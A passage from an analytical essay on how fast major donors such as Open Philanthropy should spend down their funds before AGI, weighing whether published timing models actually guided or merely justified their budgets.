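MacAskill does think the period will matter that much and, unlike Cook and Corlouer, doesn't treat AGI as a deadline after which money is useless. Critics doubted that a donor could make much difference so late. A commenter on Manifund's reply quoted the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought that by then people would be dead, have already lost control, or be winning with plenty of money available. Mowshowitz added that investing in AI might speed up the danger.

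In the comments, Carol N attributed much of this disagreement to different views of how good the future could be. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, some futures would be vastly better than others, so steering toward the best ones is worth more than preventing extinction. On that view, a donor loses less by waiting and might know better how to help once the explosion has begun. A donor who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has much less reason to wait, because the work has to succeed before the systems become dangerous.

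MacAskill's own earlier paper also supports some early spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion, such as new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies, to future AI systems, and should be preparing now. Funders could do this and still save most of a fortune if preparation is cheap, but a 5 percent limit is harder to reconcile with their argument if preparation means building institutions, physical defenses or public support.

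Another premise is that AI will end the staff shortage that now limits how fast funders and grantees can grow. If AI systems fully replace human workers, a donor could buy as much research as it wanted without recruiting anyone. MacAskill and Davidson suggest using these systems to research defenses against biological attacks, information security, how AI systems work internally, and neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics.

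But a donor would have to trust those systems. Carol N thought that giving hundreds of billions of dollars to more advanced AI and asking it to solve alignment sounded like letting AI take over. The suggestion is safest for work that people can check, such as finding flaws in software. It is most worrying for alignment itself, because the donor might be relying on the systems whose safety is in doubt. AI can already do many research tasks, so a donor could also start buying AI labor now, while people still control how it is used.

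MacAskill's main worry about his own argument is that learning to give well may require many real-world steps that AI labor can't speed up. Carol N thinks this is likely. New organizations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need to see how earlier grants turned out before they make larger ones. A commenter named Denkenberger gave two physical examples, building pilot factories and growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions, which takes a full growing season however little the analysis costs.

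MacAskill also expects what he and Davidson call "crazy philanthropic bargains." As thinking becomes cheap, other prices will change, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions could do an unusual amount of good for a while. He may be right, but donors who made their money at AI companies are likely to notice the same bargains and will have far more to spend on them. A funder would also need staff or AI systems ready to act quickly, which is another reason to build that capacity in advance.

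Saving for several years also gives donors time to change their minds about giving. MacAskill and Davidson propose that donors bind themselves by irrevocably handing their charitable funds to independent foundations with fixed constitutions. In October, on Forethought's *ForeCast*, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed why wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving to others. An irrevocable transfer protects the money from the donor's later changes of mind, but if the new trustees choose badly, the donor can't take it back. Moskovitz and Tuna would also have to give up the close involvement they have recently wanted.

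Manifund's advice has weaknesses too. The reply includes no calculation for its 30 to 50 percent figure, and Manifund runs a regranting program that would benefit from faster giving. Carol N suggested giving that program $100 million to see what happened. Another suggestion was election spending, since campaigns would spend about $20 billion on the 2026 US elections. That total shows that a donor could spend a lot quickly, but it doesn't show how much good an additional dollar would do.

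Influence over an election is one thing a donor can't buy later. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the 2026 debates would shape what candidates ran on in 2028, and that money arriving after them could not buy the same influence. The midterms took place in November, before most of the new Anthropic donors could have sold their shares.

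## Testing whether a model guided a decision or justified it

Someone could build a timing model that produces either MacAskill's 5 percent or Manifund's 30 to 50 percent. So publishing a model along with a budget does not show that the model affected the budget. To judge whether it did, readers also need to know when the funder built the model, what it did with the results, and whether its spending changed when the results did.

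### Four ways to use a model

A funder can use a timing model to set its budget, by entering its own assumptions and spending the amount the model produces. It can also use the model only to rule out very high and very low budgets, then choose within the remaining range by preference. People who never run the model can still adopt ways of thinking from it, such as comparing today's grant with the last grant a funder will ever make. Or a funder can use the model to justify a choice it has already made.

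A formal model probably sets the spending figure less often than one might expect. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss argued that a single study seldom decides a policy directly. More often, its concepts spread among officials who later can't name the source, a process she called enlightenment. She also described people using research as ammunition for a position they already held, which she considered legitimate as long as nobody distorted the findings.

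Martha Feldman and James March were more skeptical in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981). They observed that organizations gather more information than they use, and collect much of it after they have mostly decided. Managers have a reason to ask for analysis even when it changes nothing, because it signals that the organization chooses carefully.

A foundation with living donors has less need to look rigorous. Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments have to justify decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropy faces fewer such constraints. But Open Philanthropy wanted other donors to trust it, so it still had some reason to look rigorous.

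### Five tests

These questions help to separate the four uses:

- Did the funder have the model before it decided? A model finished afterward can't have guided the choice, although an early draft might have.
- Did the decision change when the model's inputs changed?
- Did the funder follow results it didn't like? If a model supports what the donors already wanted, their agreement with it reveals little.
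- Can outsiders inspect the model? This isn't evidence of influence, but without the equations and inputs nobody can check whether the budget follows from them.
- Do the funder's stated reasons cite the model? A funder can cite a model it ignored, or follow one it never mentions.

The best evidence that a model influenced a decision is that the funder followed a result it didn't want, and the weakest is a citation alone. The table applies the tests to six decisions, and splits the last in two because the funder treated global health and AI differently. Where a funder named no model of its own, the answers refer to the models that were public at the time.

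| Decision | Model came first | Moved with inputs | Followed unwelcome results | Open to inspection | Cited in reasons | Most likely role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 global health budget | Yes | Not shown | Not tested | No | Yes | Limited the range |
| 2022 global health budget | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Limited the range |
| 2021–2022 turn to faster spending | Simple models only | No sign | No | Yes | Once, as an illustration | Minor justification |
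| Future Fund's pace | Simple models only | No sign | Not tested | Yes | No | None visible |
| January 2023 longtermist bar | Yes | No sign | No | Yes | No | Ways of thinking, at most |
| 2025–2026 acceleration, global health | Yes | Yes, broadly | Not tested | Partly | Yes | Ways of thinking |
| 2025–2026 acceleration, AI safety | None known | No sign | Not tested | No | No | None visible |

### The global health budgets

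The 2022 budget is the best evidence that a model affected spending. In November 2021, Berger wrote that modest changes in GiveWell's other fundraising would not alter the planned gift of $500 million a year, but that material changes in Open Philanthropy's assets, funding bar or other opportunities might. Open Philanthropy's assets then fell by 40 percent, and it raised its bar and cut the gift to $350 million. Because Berger had named the possible reasons for a change in advance, the funder is less likely to have made them up later.

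But any funder that lost 40 percent of its assets would probably have given less. A proportional cut, which requires no model, would have brought the gift to $300 million. If $350 million was the best amount and the published returns curve is right, giving $300 million instead would have wasted about $1.4 million. By the same method, if $100 million was the best amount in 2020, repeating the previous year's $54.6 million would have wasted about $5 million. So the modeling may have moved tens of millions of dollars between years while adding only a little to the good they did. These estimates assume the model's assumptions about the future are correct, so they leave out any gain from correcting a badly wrong assumption about the value of waiting.

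According to Karnofsky, the 2020 simulation came before the choice of budget. The donors stopped at the top of its range. This is weak evidence that the simulation limited them, because nobody has reported that they wanted to give more than $100 million.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving put more weight on the donors' preference for speed, but it has published no rule for how much weight that preference gets. A model can limit the range of spending rates every year and still leave the donors to decide how fast to spend within it.

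The modeling also had more power over the total than over any single grant. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy listed "more sophisticated modeling" among several partly offsetting reasons for a bar about 20 percent lower. It also wrote that its rough calculations could not reliably tell an 800x grant from a 1,000x grant, which is a difference of the same size. Yet on the published returns curve, with n at 0.375, lowering the bar by 20 percent raises the best gift to GiveWell's charities by about 80 percent:

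0.8^(−1/0.375) = 1.81

Staff did not apply that curve mechanically. Berger imagined that GiveWell had found $5 billion of opportunities at the current bar instead of $500 million. Open Philanthropy would not have funded them all. It would have taken this as a sign that its other teams would find more good grants too, and would probably have raised the bar.

### The AI models came too late, or went unused

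Cook and Corlouer published their model 18 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. By then, Todd and MacAskill had already argued for faster spending and the Future Fund had made most of its known grants, so the published model can't have caused the turn to faster spending. But Corlouer had started on the project at a summer fellowship in 2021, so people at the funders could have heard about the work before it was published.

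Trammell's simpler models were available in time, and MacAskill cited one. In his appendix, he listed among the reasons for giving more that "even on fairly patient philanthropy models," donors should spend more than they were spending. Only the higher of the two results in his footnote, 2.4 percent, supports this claim. This is the clearest example among the six decisions of using a timing model to justify a decision rather than guide it, but it is a mild one, because MacAskill printed both results, called them illustrative and relied mostly on other reasons.

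The Future Fund's target of $100 million to $1 billion is too wide to match to a particular model. That is 0.6 to 6 percent of the $16.6 billion that Cook and Corlouer used for its backers' wealth, a range that includes both of Trammell's figures and the 4 to 6 percent that Cook's simulation later produced.

Funders already had a timing model to consult when Karnofsky announced the new longtermist bar in January 2023. Cook and Corlouer's model was three months old, and Cook had added the simulation about a month before the pause ended. Karnofsky mentioned neither the model nor the simulation. His remark that formal attempts to set the bar had not changed his decisions is the closest a funder has come to publicly judging formal models in AI safety. But the remark was about the value of grants, and he may not have been thinking of timing models.

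The resulting rate of about 4 percent was below the 5 percent minimum in Cook and Corlouer's summary, but at the bottom of the 4 to 6 percent range that did best among fixed rates in Cook's simulation. When the rate could change, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterward, whereas Karnofsky planned to start at 4 percent and let spending rise. If longtermist capital was about $3.9 billion, spending 5 percent instead of 4 would have meant another $39 million a year, and spending 8 percent another $156 million.

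Cook's exchange with Karnofsky about saving money for the last years before AGI came two months after the announcement, so it suggests agreement rather than influence.

Karnofsky would have had good reasons to ignore the model's numbers. Trammell told Cook that the model's mistakes were large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable. He also pointed out that a funder who controls only part of the budget has to consider how others will respond, which turns the problem into a game and makes it much harder to solve. Another reader thought lowering the funding bar that much would clearly be a terrible idea, and inferred that something in the model must be wrong.

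A funder can be right to doubt a model that gives a strange result, because the result is evidence against the model's assumptions. But a funder that always reasons this way will learn little from models, because it will accept the results it expected and look for errors in the rest.

### What the actual rates imply about AI timelines

A different check is to run a model backward from what a funder spent. Under Trammell's rule with n at 1, the best spending rate, s, equals the discount rate. Suppose that rate combines a constant yearly chance of AGI with his 0.5 percent for losing the money or its purpose. The median number of years to AGI, T, that would make a given rate optimal is then

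T = ln(2) / (s − 0.005)

The table applies this to the rates in AI safety and longtermist giving. For 2026 it assumes that Coefficient Giving gives $1 billion to AI safety and has set aside 30 to 50 percent of $20 billion for longtermist work.

| Spending | Rate | Median years to AGI that would make it optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy on AI, 2021 | 2.7% | 32 |
| Future Fund's target, 2022 | 0.6–6% | 13 to about 680 |
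| Longtermist budget, January 2023 | 4% | 20 |
| Longtermist budget, March 2024 | 2.7% | 32 |
| Coefficient Giving on AI, 2026 | 10–17% | 4 to 7 |

Between January 2023 and March 2024, the timeline implied by the longtermist budget grew from 20 years to 32, while many people in the field were coming to expect AGI sooner. A funder following this rule would have spent faster, but Open Philanthropy's spending rate fell because its grants did not keep up with its recovering assets. This is better evidence against a guiding model than the lack of a citation, because the rate moved in the opposite direction from what the rule implies when an important input changed. It isn't conclusive, since timelines might have less weight in a different model, and the 2024 rate depends on the assumption that the longtermist share of capital stayed the same.

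The 2026 rate looks much more like what a funder with short timelines would spend. It is close to the 12 percent that Cook and Corlouer calculated for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, though well below their 25 to 35 percent for a 2030 median. If the Anthropic stake brought total capital to, say, $30 billion, the rate would fall to 7 to 11 percent and the implied median would be 7 to 11 years.

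A budget that matches a model's recommended spending rate is weak evidence that the model guided the decision. The recommended rates in published models range from 0.5 percent to 35 percent, depending on the inputs, so almost any budget matches one of them. A larger staff, better research projects and greater wealth could also have led to the same increase without anyone calculating a rate.

### Tuna's account

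Tuna explained her change of mind about AI to Stanford PACS. For most of her time in philanthropy, she cared most about global health, where the work felt tangible. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, she was glad people were working on it but didn't share their urgency.

She came to feel the urgency as AI progress sped up. She credited the accumulating evidence of that progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to it, and said, "What changed my mind wasn't a single argument." The donors had relied on the judgment of people who saw a large, neglected opportunity, and had given them the freedom to act on it early.

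This is the best direct evidence of how one of the two donors came to support more AI safety work, and it contains no model. In the same interview, Tuna drew a lesson about pace from the years lost on lead poisoning. She said the organization reminds itself that uncertainty need not mean inaction and tries to "move faster to spend down our resources."

Her account is limited evidence because she was describing why AI came to matter to her, not how to decide what share of a fortune to give each year. People can also be wrong about what changed their minds. And if she trusted her colleagues, a model that persuaded them could have influenced her without her knowing it existed.

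### Influence through staff and shared ideas

There are some signs of this indirect influence. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that in the best allocation, the last dollar spent does equal good in every program and every year, after adjusting for investment returns. The same condition defines the best plan in Trammell's rule. Karnofsky's ideal for the longtermist bar and Coefficient Giving's 2026 argument for smoothing its global health funding both follow from this condition.

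Some staff also worked on parts of the problem. In early 2021, Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra was trying to estimate how much the "last long-termist dollar" could reduce risk. The funder wanted to know whether longtermist work could make good use of much more money, and it needed only a very cautious estimate for this, of around $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe. On that estimate, the whole $22.5 billion that Todd attributed to Moskovitz and Tuna would have reduced the risk by about 0.011 percentage points.

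Such a figure could help a funder divide its money between causes, but setting a yearly budget also requires an estimate of how the value of a dollar changes over time. Cotra's project is evidence that the funder did formal work on the longtermist bar, but not that this work affected how fast it gave.

The main objection to the case for indirect influence is that people can reach the same ideas without a model. Good Ventures was already comparing its grants with later cash transfers in 2015, years before Open Philanthropy built its simulation. The case for smoothing spending depends only on diminishing returns, which anyone who has budgeted a monthly salary understands.

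More convincing evidence that a model guided the decision would be a conclusion that informal reasoning probably would not have produced. The global health budgets have one, the rule of spending 8 to 10 percent a year. That is much faster than spending the money down in equal annual amounts over 50 years, and the rule depends on how quickly opportunities fade. The longtermist budget has no equivalent, since its reference points came from the annuity formula.

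### Silence and rationalization

No large AI safety funder appears to have said that it used Cook and Corlouer's model, either when it set a budget or afterward, though one could have used it privately. Cook began the project with the narrower question of how to fund work against AI systems that might cause suffering on a vast scale. One large funder pays for most of that work, which matches the model's assumption of a single funder. It is not publicly known whether that funder ever ran the model.

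How much the silence counts depends on how likely a funder would be to mention a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 30 percent chance that a timing model shaped the AI budget, and that a funder influenced in this way would mention it 60 percent of the time. Hearing nothing lowers the chance to 15 percent:

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.15

If the funder would mention a guiding model only 20 percent of the time, the chance that one guided the decision stays at 26 percent. Open Philanthropy and its successor cited their modeling for global health in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2026, so their silence about modeling for AI safety is stronger evidence against a guiding model than the same silence from a funder that never explains its decisions. But they have always published less about longtermist grants, and the 2023 tiers are still secret.

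A missing citation is not evidence of rationalization either, because a funder that cites no model, as in January 2023, can't be using one to justify its decision publicly. Showing that a funder used a model to justify a decision it had already made would require evidence that it looked for a model after choosing, changed the inputs until the answer fit, or hid contrary results. No such evidence has become public for any of the six decisions.

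Rationalization would have been easiest with the 2020 budget, because the donors wanted to spend quickly and the simulation was private. But Karnofsky reported that the donors' preference had decided the final figure, which a funder trying to disguise that influence would have left out. He also reported that the staff had accounted for GiveWell's wish to grow gradually, which probably lowered the first year's budget. Both disclosures make rationalization less likely but don't rule it out. Dated copies of the simulation would be stronger evidence, because they would show whether anyone changed the inputs after seeing the first results.
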